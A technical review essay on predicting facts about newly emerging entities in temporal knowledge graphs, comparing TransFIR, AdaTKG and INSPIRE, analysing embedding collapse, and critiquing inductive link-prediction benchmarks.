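TransFIR beat the earlier models with all four encoders, so its advantage doesn't depend on any one of them. But Qwen3-Embedding, from 2025, is by far the newest and gave the worst results on two of the three datasets. If accuracy depended mainly on how much world knowledge an encoder contains, Qwen3-Embedding would probably have done best. TransFIR may need only a rough sorting of names into groups, which an older encoder can do equally well. Zhao and colleagues may also have chosen the number of clusters and other settings to suit BERT, which would put the other encoders at a disadvantage.

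### Names that reveal too little

TransFIR's failures show how much it depends on informative names. On day 184 of ICEWS14, a Nigerian court judge investigates Bala Ngilari, who has no earlier facts in the dataset. Zhao and colleagues explain that TransFIR failed to predict this because his name doesn't contain enough information to put him in the right cluster. Unlike "Presidential Candidate (Mexico)", the name "Bala Ngilari" doesn't include a role or a country. One sentence describing him as a Nigerian politician would have supplied both.

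Many ICEWS names are more like the first kind. Examples from Zhao and colleagues' clusters include "Citizen (Nigeria)", "Student (Thailand)" and "Children (Canada)". These names are practically type labels, so grouping the entities by name works well. A graph of customers or private individuals, with names but no roles, would be much harder for this method.

GDELT has the opposite problem, because its labels contain information the encoder can't easily extract. In "EGYPT (EGY@ OPP REF LEG SPY", for example, "OPP" stands for the political opposition and "LEG" for the legislature, but little of BERT's training text uses "LEG" this way. This may be why TransFIR sometimes did better on GDELT without the text. Translating the codes into ordinary words before encoding them would be an easy test. As a broader remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose adding descriptions from outside sources or language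 models.

### Whether a type is enough

One objection to this approach is that the model learns only what kind of thing a new entity is. TransFIR might learn that Takata is a company and that companies often receive statements from newspapers, but it would have no information about Takata itself. It would use the same history for any two new companies in the same cluster.

How much this matters depends on where the new entity appears. ICEWS14 has 1,301 emerging entities. If all of them had yet to appear and a model couldn't tell them apart, its expected reciprocal rank on a new answer entity would be at most 0.006. If they were divided evenly among 50 clusters and the model always chose the right cluster, the ceiling would rise to 0.15, but the model would still be guessing among about 26 entities.

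When a new entity appears in the question, its type can be enough to predict the answer. If new foreign ministers usually meet the same few governments first, the model doesn't need to know anything else about the latest one. This reply to the objection probably holds for many questions in ICEWS, where entities often act in official roles. But TransFIR had the right answer in its top ten for only about a third of the ICEWS14 questions involving emerging entities, even though many of the names include the country.

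The objection is also weaker against richer side information than against clusters of names. To match the encoder's MRR of 0.493 on Wikidata5M, a model given only entity types would have to divide the new entities into groups of four or five and always choose the right group. The descriptions must therefore have supplied much more than broad types.

The paintings are an even clearer case. They all have the same type, artwork, so a model that knew only the type would have to give the same answer for all of them. Efthymiou and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image vectors to name the artist of each work, and it chose correctly from about 4,200 artists 64.7% of the time.

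Even a detailed description may not contain the fact needed to answer a particular question. Suppose two candidates for the Mexican presidency first appear in the graph on the same day, with similar careers and party positions, and the government criticises one of them. A model could infer from their descriptions that both are plausible targets, but the government might have criticised that candidate because of a speech he or she gave that morning.

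## The view that models should learn from an entity's first facts

Once the government has criticised one of the two presidential candidates, a model can use that fact in the graph to tell them apart and no longer needs a description. An entity lacks a history only at its first time step. On this view, the main concern is how much a model learns from the first few facts that follow.

The argument is strongest over long periods. The test period of ICEWS05-15 lasts more than three years, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that 83% of the questions with a newcomer as the answer come after that newcomer's first appearance. A model that fails on a newcomer's first day could still do well on most of these questions.

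Retraining is usually too slow to keep up with the new facts. The main part of INSPIRE took over five hours to train on GDELT, where a new time step begins every 15 minutes. The model therefore has to use new facts while its parameters stay fixed.

### Averages over neighbours and over similar entities

The simplest method gives a new entity the average of its neighbours' vectors. Suppose the Mexican candidate has made a statement to the Government of Mexico, whose vector is (1, 1) in the six-entity example, and has visited France, whose vector is (1, 2). The candidate's vector is then (1, 1.5).

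Bhowmik and de Melo (2020), in *Explainable Link Prediction for Emerging Entities in Knowledge Graphs*, weight the neighbours by their relevance to the question. A person's place of birth, for instance, is good evidence of nationality, so it should count for more in questions about it. If the weights for the question about the candidate were 0.9 for the statement and 0.1 for the visit, the vector would be (1, 1.1).

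Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2021) point out in *TimeTraveler* that an average over one or two neighbours contains little information. They also use known entities that have taken part in the same relation. In their example, someone asks which team the basketball player Evan Mobley will play for in 2022, but he isn't in the graph. The relation "plays for" implies that he is a player, so the average vector of known players is a better starting point than random numbers.

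TimeTraveler calls this the inductive mean. It combines the entity's current vector with the average for the relation:

new vector = μ × current vector + (1 − μ) × average for the relation

The researchers choose a μ between 0 and 1. Suppose the Government of Kenya joins the six-entity graph with the random vector (0.3, −0.4), and the question is whom it will negotiate with. France, Germany and the Government of Mexico have all appeared first in a negotiation, and their vectors average (1.33, 1.33). With μ = 0.5, Kenya's vector for this question is (0.82, 0.47). If Kenya then negotiates with Canada, the model stores that vector, and the next question about Kenya's negotiations uses (1.08, 0.90), in which the random vector has a weight of a quarter instead of a half.

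This average ignores the partner, so Kenya would get the same vector if it had negotiated with France instead. The partner does affect the rest of the model, which searches for an answer by walking from entity to entity along past facts. But the walk can't leave or reach an entity that has no facts, so the better starting vector is useful only after the first fact.

A year later, in *Learning to Sample and Aggregate*, Wang, Li and colleagues treated predicting new entities' future facts from very few observations as a separate problem, which they called few-shot temporal knowledge graph reasoning.

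### Whether a few facts help

In their "Unknown" test, Zhao and colleagues evaluated methods on new entities only after their first appearance, when a few facts about them were available. Every method did better than it had on first appearances, and TransFIR still did best on all four datasets.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that even a brief history helps. That is likely, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect, because the later questions involve only entities that appear at least twice, and entities that appear more often may be easier to predict for other reasons. A better test would ask the later questions twice, once with the new entity's earlier facts available and once with them hidden.

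### A running average for each entity

*AdaTKG* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives every entity a memory that the model updates each time the entity takes part in a fact. The memory is an exponential moving average, so older observations gradually lose weight, at a rate set by a single learned number that all entities share. Because the model has no separate parameters for each entity, a new entity can have a memory too.

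INSPIRE uses a version of the same rule:

new memory = ρ × old memory + (1 − ρ) × latest observation

The latest observation is the average of the vectors the model computed for that day's questions about the entity. If ρ were 0.8, a newcomer's first observation would have a weight of 0.2. After five active days, its observations would have a combined weight of 0.67, and the empty starting memory would still have a weight of 0.33.

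A smaller ρ would make the model learn faster from the first fact but also forget faster. With ρ = 0.5, an observation's weight falls by a factor of about 1,000 over the next ten active days, which might be too fast for a government that is in the news every day. Because all entities share the same ρ, its value has to be a compromise between what suits new entities and what suits established ones.

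### How INSPIRE combines names, memories and facts

INSPIRE trains in two stages. The first stage builds on TransFIR, with its clusters of similar names and its chains of past facts, and adds a memory for every entity in the candidate catalogue. The model mixes the two sources for each candidate answer:

candidate vector = (1 − g) × cluster pattern + g × memory

A small network computes the gate g, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each position of the vector. If the candidate has no memory, g is zero and the model uses only the cluster pattern. (The model also rescales the result to length 1.)

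Most training questions involve entities with long histories, so the network could learn to rely too much on memory. To counter this, Zhang, Gao and colleagues hide histories at random during training, which gives the model practice at treating a familiar entity such as France as if it were new. On ICEWS14, they hide the history of the entity in the question 20% of the time and the memory of each catalogue entity 50% of the time.

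The practice helped on only two of the four datasets. These are the emerging MRRs of the complete model:

| Dataset | Histories never hidden | Histories hidden at the chosen rates |
|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 0.2143 | 0.2264 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.1725 | 0.1877 |
| ICEWS05-15 | 0.2695 | 0.2587 |
| GDELT | 0.2002 | 0.1623 |

The researchers chose the rates on validation data, but on ICEWS05-15 and GDELT the best setting for the validation period was not the best for the test period.

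The second stage freezes everything learned so far and trains a small additional module with about 200,000 parameters. For each entity, the module keeps an estimate, which is a vector of 64 numbers, and a precision, which measures how reliable the estimate is. Both start from the entity's name. The module then takes up to 32 of the entity's most recent facts, however old they are, and computes a vector from each one's relation, partner and direction. It combines the name and the facts by a standard Bayesian formula:

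estimate = (p₀ × m₀ + p × m) ÷ (p₀ + p)

Here m₀ is the estimate from the name and p₀ is its precision, while m is the weighted average of the vectors from the facts and p is their combined precision. With no facts, p is zero and the estimate depends only on the name. As facts accumulate, p grows and the name matters less, so the balance shifts at a different time for each entity, which AdaTKG's fixed ρ doesn't allow.

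### Discounting repeated events

If p simply grew with the number of facts, a burst of near-identical news reports would look like strong evidence. INSPIRE therefore assumes that similar facts have similar errors. Each fact has an error variance of 1.5, and two facts share 0.5 of it if they are identical and none if they are completely unrelated. The standard method for weighting correlated measurements then gives each of k identical facts a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5k), so their combined precision is

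p = k ÷ (1 + 0.5k)

For k unrelated facts, the precision is k ÷ 1.5. The last two columns below show the weight of the facts in the final estimate, if the name has a precision of 1:

| Number of facts | Precision, identical | Precision, unrelated | Weight, identical | Weight, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.43 | 3.33 | 59% | 77% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 13.33 | 65% | 93% |

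Three unrelated facts have a precision of 2. Identical facts never reach that precision, however often the event recurs, so even twenty repeats of one event count for less.

Takata's history shows why this might matter. When Takata first appears, INSPIRE has only the company's name as input. Six facts are recorded by day 332. Two are isolated contacts on days 310 and 317, and one is a statement from Jay Rockefeller on day 328. The other three are contacts from the US government, including identical demands on days 323 and 330. A model that looked back only 14 days would miss the two earliest facts, while one that treated all six as independent would count the demand twice. INSPIRE keeps all six but gives the two demands a combined precision of 1, compared with 1.33 for two unrelated facts.

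The module scores an answer by measuring the distance between the candidate's estimate and the position the question points to. The same distance lowers the candidate's score more when the estimates are precise. The module adds the result to the score from the first stage. After each time step, the program stores the new facts and updates the memories, but it doesn't change any learned parameters.

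The discount did little to improve predictions about newcomers. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats all facts as independent, overall MRR fell slightly on every dataset (from 0.4305 to 0.4254 on ICEWS14, for example). But over all questions whose answer was a newcomer, including later appearances, MRR rose on three of the four datasets, most of all on GDELT, from 0.1639 to 0.2112. On ICEWS05-15, where newcomers have the most time to build up a history, the scores were almost the same (0.2878 with the discount and 0.2870 without). These results don't show that discounting repeats improves predictions about entities like Takata, although Takata illustrates the idea well.

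### New entities in the question and in the answer

Zhang, Gao and colleagues reran TransFIR and AdaTKG and compared them with INSPIRE. On emerging questions as a whole, INSPIRE's MRR was between 17% and 89% higher than that of the better of the two. They also separated questions about a newcomer from questions whose answer is a newcomer:

| Dataset | Newcomer's role | TransFIR | AdaTKG | INSPIRE |
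|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | In the question | 0.2115 | 0.2430 | 0.2797 |
| ICEWS14 | The answer | 0.1119 | 0.0956 | 0.1679 |
| ICEWS18 | In the question | 0.1624 | 0.2224 | 0.2449 |
| ICEWS18 | The answer | 0.0685 | 0.0644 | 0.1291 |
| ICEWS05-15 | In the question | 0.2499 | 0.2808 | 0.3125 |
| ICEWS05-15 | The answer | 0.1768 | 0.1667 | 0.2114 |
| GDELT | In the question | 0.0919 | 0.1263 | 0.1072 |
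| GDELT | The answer | 0.0801 | 0.0340 | 0.2176 |

On all four datasets, AdaTKG did better than TransFIR when the newcomer was in the question and worse when it was the answer. When the newcomer was the answer, the gap was small on the ICEWS datasets, but on GDELT AdaTKG scored 0.0340, less than half of TransFIR's 0.0801. Averaging over both roles would hide most of this difference. INSPIRE had the highest score in every case except when a GDELT newcomer was in the question, where AdaTKG led. All these results come from a single random seed.

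Zhang, Gao and colleagues think AdaTKG does badly on new answers because it mainly updates the memories of entities that questions are about, which lets established candidates gain an advantage over new ones. INSPIRE reads the memories of the whole catalogue to correct for this. Their experiments only partly support this explanation. With no histories hidden and without the second stage, reading the whole catalogue raised MRR on new answers from 0.1851 to 0.1967 on ICEWS05-15 and from 0.1853 to 0.2137 on GDELT, but lowered it from 0.1658 to 0.1496 on ICEWS14 and from 0.1104 to 0.0861 on ICEWS18.

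Every question in the table is asked when a newcomer first appears, so none of these differences can come from learning the newcomer's facts. AdaTKG's advantage on questions about newcomers probably comes from its memories of the known candidates. Zhang, Gao and colleagues attribute INSPIRE's gains on new answers to the newcomers' names and to lower scores for competing candidates that were already known. Testing the view requires questions asked after a newcomer's first appearance.

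### Accuracy as facts accumulate

The published averages and question counts are enough to work out each model's MRR before and after a newcomer has any facts. These figures cover all questions whose answer is a newcomer, including the few in which both entities are new:

| Dataset | Time of question | TransFIR | AdaTKG | INSPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | First appearance | 0.118 | 0.102 | 0.179 |
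| ICEWS14 | Later | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.212 |
| ICEWS18 | First appearance | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| ICEWS18 | Later | 0.103 | 0.117 | 0.190 |
| ICEWS05-15 | First appearance | 0.176 | 0.165 | 0.207 |
| ICEWS05-15 | Later | 0.266 | 0.241 | 0.304 |
| GDELT | First appearance | 0.080 | 0.034 | 0.217 |
| GDELT | Later | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.076 |

On the ICEWS datasets, all three models do better once a new entity has some facts. But INSPIRE already has most of its lead over TransFIR when the entity first appears. On ICEWS14, for example, the lead is 0.061 at first appearance and 0.073 later, so INSPIRE may also use early facts somewhat better than TransFIR does.

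More facts don't always go with better accuracy. On GDELT, by contrast, INSPIRE's score falls by almost two thirds after an entity's first appearance, and TransFIR's also drops. The new entities that reappear in GDELT may be harder to predict, since the two rows again cover different questions.

Comparing INSPIRE with its first stage is fairer, because both are tested on the same questions. The second stage raised MRR from 0.1852 to 0.2407 for ICEWS18 newcomers with six to ten earlier facts, and more than doubled MRR for GDELT newcomers with one. These gains include the effects of names and of changes to rival candidates, so they too are only indirect evidence about the value of the newcomer's own facts. For newcomers with more than ten earlier facts, the second stage slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets, though only 16 newcomers in ICEWS18 and nine in GDELT had that many.

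### Newcomers that never return

The argument that having no history is a brief stage applies only to new entities that come back, and many don't, at least within the test period. In ICEWS18, 70.35% of the questions whose answer is a new entity come before that entity has any recorded fact. The figure is about 62% in both ICEWS14 and GDELT.

Counts of newcomers by number of earlier facts show that at least 72% of those in ICEWS18 take part in no further facts after their first time step, as do at least 63% in ICEWS14 and at least 57% in GDELT. Some of these newcomers first appear near the end of the data and may have appeared again after it ended, since the test periods last between about nine days and three and a half months. For the rest, a model that needs an entity's first fact would have nothing left to predict once it had that fact.

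Even in ICEWS05-15, a few frequent newcomers account for most of the later questions. Of the 10,206 questions that come after a newcomer's first appearance, 198 of the 1,593 newcomers are the answers to 6,329. As on ICEWS14, INSPIRE's MRR on newcomers is much lower when each entity counts equally (0.1581) than when each question does (0.2878).

INSPIRE also needs each entity's name and a complete catalogue of candidates in advance. The model could rank Takata as an answer only because Takata was in the catalogue before its first appearance. A live system would first have to discover that Takata exists, a problem that Zhang, Gao and colleagues leave to future work.

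## Whether collapse causes the errors or only accompanies them

Collapse could explain the low scores, since a model that gives Takata and the Mexican presidential candidate almost the same vector will have trouble choosing between them. But the model also has no information about either of them, and it might do just as badly if their vectors were far apart. Restoring the spread of the new entities' vectors alone should restore accuracy if collapse causes the errors, but do little if missing information causes them.

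Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to collapse, and their main evidence comes from TransFIR. On ICEWS14, its Collapse Ratio is 0.8677, about 158 times LogCL's 0.0055, and its MRR on emerging questions is 25% higher. They report that the ratio also improved on the other three datasets, where TransFIR was again more accurate.

This comparison changes two things at once. TransFIR's frozen text vectors keep the spread they had before training, but they also contain information about roles and countries, which could explain the better ranking by itself. Accuracy generally fell when Zhao and colleagues replaced the text vectors with random ones, which points towards the information as the explanation, but they don't report the Collapse Ratio for that version.

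The other models in their comparison don't show a simple link between collapse and accuracy either. LogCL, which they showed to collapse, is the best earlier model on ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15. TLogic uses rules and has no entity vectors that could collapse, but its MRR on ICEWS14 is only 0.0122, about an eleventh of LogCL's, so avoiding collapse is not enough to make a model accurate. Collapse could still be harmful, because LogCL might do better without it and the models it beat may also have collapsed.

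### Training on a shorter period

Some older models improved slightly when the training period covered only the first 20% of the timeline, which is another hint that collapse matters. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to weaker collapse. The test period in that split covered the last 70% of the timeline, compared with 10% in the split with the most training data.

Changing the split also changes the test questions. With a 10% test period, an ICEWS14 entity counts as emerging only if it first appears after about 25 November. With a 70% test period, the cut-off is about 20 April, so the emerging entities include people and organisations that were in the news for much of the year. These may be easier to predict than entities that weren't mentioned until December. Testing the suggestion about collapse would require keeping the test questions fixed, varying only the number of passes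 over the training data, and measuring the Collapse Ratio each time.

### What shrinking does to a ranking

A low Collapse Ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the ability to rank new entities against one another. Suppose the model scores each candidate by the dot product of a query vector q and the candidate's vector. Write the vector of new entity e as m + δ_e, where m is the average of all the new entities' vectors and δ_e is the entity's difference from that average. If training multiplies every δ_e by the same positive number c, the Collapse Ratio is also multiplied by c, and the entity's score becomes

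q · m + c (q · δ_e)

The first term is the same for every new entity, and the second keeps the new entities in their original order. For example, suppose the Mexican candidate scores 1, Takata scores −1 and their average is 0. With c = 0.0055, the scores become 0.0055 and −0.0055, and the candidate still ranks above Takata. But the candidate used to rank above a known entity that scores 0.5, and now ranks below it.

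Uniform shrinking changes only how new entities rank against known ones. Uneven shrinking can do more damage because it may flatten directions that contained useful differences. In LogCL, the differences between new entities started out random, so training could destroy little useful order among them.

The position of the whole group also matters, and the Collapse Ratio does not measure it. Suppose none of the 1,301 emerging entities in ICEWS14 has appeared yet, and the model gives them all the same score. The expected reciprocal rank of a correct answer from this group is 0.0060 if the group ranks above all 5,827 known entities, and 0.00015, about 38 times lower, if it ranks below them. The spread is zero in both cases. A random ordering of all entities gives 0.0013.

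Restoring spread without adding information could therefore raise MRR on new answers by ranking some of them above competing known entities by chance, but the gain would be tiny. In the rerun by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, TransFIR scored 0.1119 on questions with a new answer in ICEWS14, nearly 19 times the best-case score for spread without information.

### New answers and new questions

When the new entity is the answer, it has to rank above every other candidate, so both its position and its distance from other new entities affect the result. When it is in the question, its vector is only part of the input. Even if collapse gives two new entities the same vector, the model can still use the relation and the histories of the known candidates. One shared ranking could even be better than two rankings from random vectors, which would differ only by chance.

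This may be how LogCL does so well despite its collapse. Its score of 0.1354 on ICEWS14 averages questions about newcomers and questions whose answers are new, which are equally common apart from a few in which both entities are new. If LogCL scored zero on every new answer, it would need about 0.27 on questions about newcomers, which is plausible because INSPIRE scored 0.2797 on them. On ICEWS05-15, the same calculation requires 0.38, well above INSPIRE's 0.3125, so LogCL probably ranked some new answers well there. The comparison is rough because the two papers treat other true answers differently, and settling the matter would take separate LogCL scores for each kind of question.

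A gap in accuracy between questions that contain a new entity and questions whose answer is one is not by itself evidence of collapse. TransFIR's vectors are well spread, but its MRR on ICEWS14 is nearly twice as high on the first kind.

### Moving the rivals instead of the newcomer

INSPIRE provides evidence that a new answer can rise in the ranking without a change to its vector. Its second stage raised MRR on new answers from 0.1025 to 0.1291 on ICEWS18 and from 0.1541 to 0.2176 on GDELT. None of these answers had earlier facts, so the gain couldn't have come from learning their histories.

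To find the source, Zhang, Gao and colleagues froze the trained model and switched parts of the second stage on and off. They separated the effects of the text, of facts about the entity in the question, and of facts about the candidate answers. Because the effect of one set of facts can depend on whether the other is already switched on, they averaged each set's effect over both orders of switching them on (Shapley allocation).

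Facts about the candidates accounted for 72.8% of the gain on ICEWS18 and 69.9% on GDELT. On ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15, the text accounted for the largest share. Facts about the entity in the question contributed almost nothing or slightly lowered the score.

The facts help because they make the estimates for known candidates more precise. Apart from a scaling factor, and with one position instead of INSPIRE's 64, the second stage adds

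−½ (d ÷ V + ln V)

to a candidate's score. Here d is the squared distance between the candidate's estimate and the position that the question points to, and V is the total uncertainty. Suppose facts about a rival reduce V from 2 to 1. If the rival is a poor match with d = 8, its added score drops from −2.35 to −4. If it is a good match with d = 0.5, its added score rises from −0.47 to −0.25. Poor matches fall behind, and a newcomer that was just below them moves up.

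This mainly helps new answers that already rank near the top. Depending on the dataset, the second stage moved 29% to 62% of new answers from second or third place to first. Of those ranked below 100th, 84% to 99% stayed there, because demoting a few competing answers can't make up for a very low initial score.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the position of the group. INSPIRE's training includes a penalty that stops the second stage from giving entities without facts a higher or lower average score than the rest. Removing the penalty raised MRR on new answers in all four datasets:

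| Dataset | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 0.1679 | 0.2127 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.1291 | 0.1499 |
| ICEWS05-15 | 0.2114 | 0.2411 |
| GDELT | 0.2176 | 0.2236 |

Without the penalty, the second stage favoured new entities even when they were not the answer. On ICEWS14 their average advantage was 1.35, enough to multiply a new entity's odds against a known one by almost four. This shift helps new answers without making them easier to tell apart. But new entities also overtake known entities that are the right answer, and overall MRR fell on ICEWS14 and GDELT. The researchers retrained the second stage without the penalty, so the shift may not explain the whole gain.

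No one has shown that INSPIRE, which starts from text vectors, has LogCL's severe collapse. Its results show that some errors on new answers come from the scores of known entities, and spreading out the new entities' vectors would not correct those errors. The results don't rule out that collapse does further harm in LogCL.

### Studies that change the spread directly

Research on recommendation and image classification has manipulated spread more directly. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Recommendation with Controllable Diversification*, worked with SASRec, a model that predicts a shopper's next purchase from earlier ones. Its item embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Fan and colleagues measured this with singular values, which are large for directions with a lot of variation, and added a training term that rewards a high value of

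(sum of the singular values) ÷ (square root of the sum of their squares)

With two directions, singular values of 10 and 1 give 1.09, while 7 and 7 give 1.41, so the term favours even spread. They applied it to the item embeddings and to the vectors that summarise each shopper's history, and called the resulting model SPMRec. They also tried two simpler penalties, the cosine regularisation developed for word embeddings and a Euclidean penalty that pushes all items apart. The scores below are NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit the higher the right item ranks within the top ten:

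| Amazon category | SASRec | With cosine penalty | With Euclidean penalty | SPMRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.0343 | 0.0314 | 0.0264 | 0.0418 |
| Tools | 0.0240 | 0.0240 | 0.0186 | 0.0290 |
| Toys | 0.0465 | 0.0367 | 0.0432 | 0.0503 |
| Office | 0.0534 | 0.0500 | 0.0472 | 0.0593 |

SPMRec's gains show that a change in spread can improve accuracy. But the two simpler penalties never improved it and usually lowered it, and SPMRec's accuracy dropped when Fan and colleagues gave the new term too much weight. Larger changes in spread also didn't always bring larger gains. Their measure of how evenly the shoppers' vectors were spread rose most on Office, by 41%, but accuracy there rose by 11%, while on Tools both rose by 21%. Unlike entities absent from training, these items also have purchase histories, so keeping their vectors apart can preserve information learned from those histories.

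Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied new classes of image. Neural collapse is the tendency of a trained classifier to give all images of the same class nearly the same vector. Unlike LogCL's collapse, it affects the examples of known classes. The researchers trained networks on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the distance between each image's vector and its nearest neighbour in the batch. This penalty grows without limit as two vectors merge.

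They then tested how useful the vectors were for classes in eight other datasets, including birds, flowers and aircraft. With the VGG17 network, the penalty reduced the average error by 2.71 percentage points, to 41.85%. Replacing batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, also weakened the collapse and reduced the error by 10.11 points, though this change may also have helped in other ways. On ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, the full method made almost no difference (52.63% instead of 52.68%).

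This is reasonable evidence that collapse can harm performance on new classes, but the test gives the model far more information than an emerging entity does. Harun and colleagues trained a new classifier on labelled images from each of the eight datasets. A photograph of an unfamiliar bird also shows its colour and shape, which a network can preserve and use later, while a random row for Takata contains no such details.

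*DiffCold* (2026) comes closer to testing whether well-spread vectors help when they carry no information about the items. Its model for recommending new items starts with a rough vector for each item and refines it in steps. In one variant, the starting vectors were random noise instead of being based on the items' content. Noise is well spread, but it made the model much worse at matching new items to users. Starting from the average vector of a cluster of similar items worked better, even though all items in a cluster then share the same starting point.

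### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train LogCL as usual but leave the unseen entities out of the softmax. Training would then never treat them as wrong answers, so it would not move their rows. A second version would keep them in the softmax but freeze their rows, as Yu, Song and colleagues did with rare words. Training could still lower these entities' scores by turning the query vectors away from their rows. In the first version, training would lower the scores of known wrong answers but not those of the unseen entities, which might then rank too high. Comparing the two versions would help separate the effect of spread from that of position.

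In both cases, the researchers would need to measure the Collapse Ratio after LogCL's shared graph layers as well as in the table, since those layers could shrink the vectors again.

Another experiment would need no retraining. In a trained LogCL, one could keep the average of the new entities' vectors fixed and multiply each vector's difference from that average by about 182. This would raise the Collapse Ratio from 0.0055 to 1 without adding any information. If collapse is the main cause of the errors, MRR on new answers should rise far above 0.006, the level a model could reach on ICEWS14 without distinguishing between new entities. If MRR stays near or below that level, the missing information is the more serious problem.

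The opposite experiment would start with informative vectors and remove their spread. In a model that uses text and scores by dot product, one could shrink the differences between the new entities' vectors to 0.0055 of their original size, then add the same constant to all their scores to correct the group's position. If the new entities still ranked well, that would show that a severe collapse did little harm.

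## Whether the benchmarks test reasoning about new entities

The evidence so far comes from benchmark scores, but on some benchmarks a model can score well without reasoning about new entities. The clearest cases involve static graphs, where two groups found in 2024 that very crude methods could match or approach the best models.

### Ranking among 50 random candidates

Because GraIL is slow, Teru and colleagues ranked each right answer within a random sample of 50 candidates, and most later papers on inductive link prediction did the same. In *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024), Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt argue that this makes the task far too easy. A random sample from Freebase contains places, films, professions and currencies. If the question is who is married to Paul, only a few of the 50 candidates will be people, and a model can ignore the rest.

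Suppose a graph has 3,051 entities, like the largest of the FB15k-237 test graphs, and 300 of them are people. Asked for someone's spouse, a model that has learned nothing about who marries whom, only that spouses are people, ranks all the people above everything else in random order. If it ranks every entity, the right answer is in its top ten 10 times out of 300, or about 3% of the time. If it ranks only the right answer and 49 randomly sampled entities, on average only 49 × 299 ÷ 3,050, or 4.8, of the 49 are people, so the right answer is in its top ten more than 99% of the time.

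Ott and colleagues built a baseline that works much like this. It learns rules about types from the training graph, such as "an entity that has a capital city probably has a currency". It then ranks candidates by the most reliable rule that fits them and ignores the entity in the question. They compared it with published models, including NodePiece, which builds an entity's vector from the relations around it, and AnyBURL, which mines rules. These are the shares of questions with the right answer in the top ten, averaged over the four versions of FB15k-237:

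| Method | 50 random candidates | All entities |
|---|---|---|
| Type baseline | 0.938 | 0.300 |
| NodePiece | 0.926 | 0.450 |
| AnyBURL | 0.753 | 0.584 |

With 50 candidates, the baseline beat all 13 published models. On WN18RR it scored 0.240, close to the 0.2 expected from random ordering, because word meanings don't fall into clear types.

The sample also affected the order of the models, so comparisons based on it could be misleading even though every model was given the same test. NodePiece went from well ahead of AnyBURL to well behind it, probably because the relations around an entity mostly indicate its type. NBFNet's score fell by 0.257, but it was still the best model on FB15k-237, so its lead there didn't depend on the flaw.

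For models too slow for a full ranking, Ott and colleagues published sets of 50 wrong answers of a suitable type. For example, the wrong answers to a question about which artist plays indie rock include Katy Perry and AC/DC. They add that the problem also affects tests that compare each true fact with one random false fact. Teru and colleagues used this kind of test to measure the value of GraIL's position labels.

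Full ranking has become more common. The recent work on emerging entities, for example, ranks answers against the whole catalogue.

### Short paths to the right answer

Full ranking doesn't remove every shortcut. In *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024) ranked entities by personalised PageRank, which requires no training and ignores relation types. An entity's score is the share of time a random walker spends there. The walker starts at the entity in the question and follows links at random, with a fixed chance of jumping back to the start at each step.

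In the six-entity graph, a random walk that starts at France and has a 15% chance of jumping back to France at each step spends 21% of its time at the Prime Minister of Romania, 19% at Germany, 13% at Canada, 9% at the Government of Romania and 5% at the Government of Mexico. These scores are the same whether the question is whom France will negotiate with or whom it will visit.

PageRank should be a poor way to predict links, and on the original FB15k-237 it puts the right answer in the top ten for only 2.7% of questions. On the four inductive datasets made from FB15k-237, it does so for an average of 42.7%. Across the inductive benchmarks, PageRank scored on average only 25% to 29% below the best trained models.

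Shomer and colleagues traced this to how researchers make the datasets. They pick some entities from a large graph, collect the links around them to form a training graph, delete those links, and repeat this on what remains to form a test graph. The deletions lengthen the paths between entities. Two entities in a true fact usually stay close because several short routes connect them, while a wrong pair has fewer routes and often ends up far apart. Across 25 datasets, the difference in distance between true and wrong pairs had a correlation of 0.87 with PageRank's accuracy.

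Their replacement datasets come from dividing the original graph into communities with many links inside them and few between them. One community becomes the training graph and others become test graphs. Because the division cuts few links, distances stay closer to those in the original. These are the percentages of questions with the right answer in the top ten:

| Method | WN18RR, old | WN18RR, new | FB15k-237 with new relations, old | FB15k-237 with new relations, new |
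|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 66.0 | 45.1 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| InGram | 49.9 | 23.0 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| RED-GNN | 70.6 | 50.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| NBFNet | 72.2 | 52.5 | 24.8 | 26.9 |

On the new WN18RR test graphs, all the models lost accuracy, as did PageRank. On the new FB15k-237 graphs, PageRank's score halved, but RED-GNN and NBFNet, which both spread a signal from the entity in the question, did slightly better than on the old ones. The old and new graphs also differ in other ways, so the shortcut may not explain every change.

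Nearby entities are more likely to be linked, so a model should use distance, but the deletions in the older datasets exaggerated how much distance helps. There is good evidence that the better models do more than measure distance. On the new datasets from HetioNet, a biomedical graph, PageRank had the right answer in its top ten for 2% to 3% of questions, compared with 73% and 77% for NBFNet on the two test graphs. Without any training on the new datasets, ULTRA was about as accurate as the best models trained on them when only the entities were new, and clearly better when the relations were new as well.

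In all these tests, the new entities come with links. A random walker can't leave an entity without links, so PageRank doesn't help with emerging entities. The tests for emerging entities have different weaknesses.

### A catalogue that lists future entities

The ICEWS14 catalogue contains every entity in the dataset, including the 1,301 that are absent from the training data. Zhao and colleagues compute TransFIR's training loss over the whole catalogue, so the model processes these 1,301 entities many times before they appear, as wrong answers to every training question. The entities' text vectors are frozen, but the scoring network can still learn to give low scores to names like theirs.

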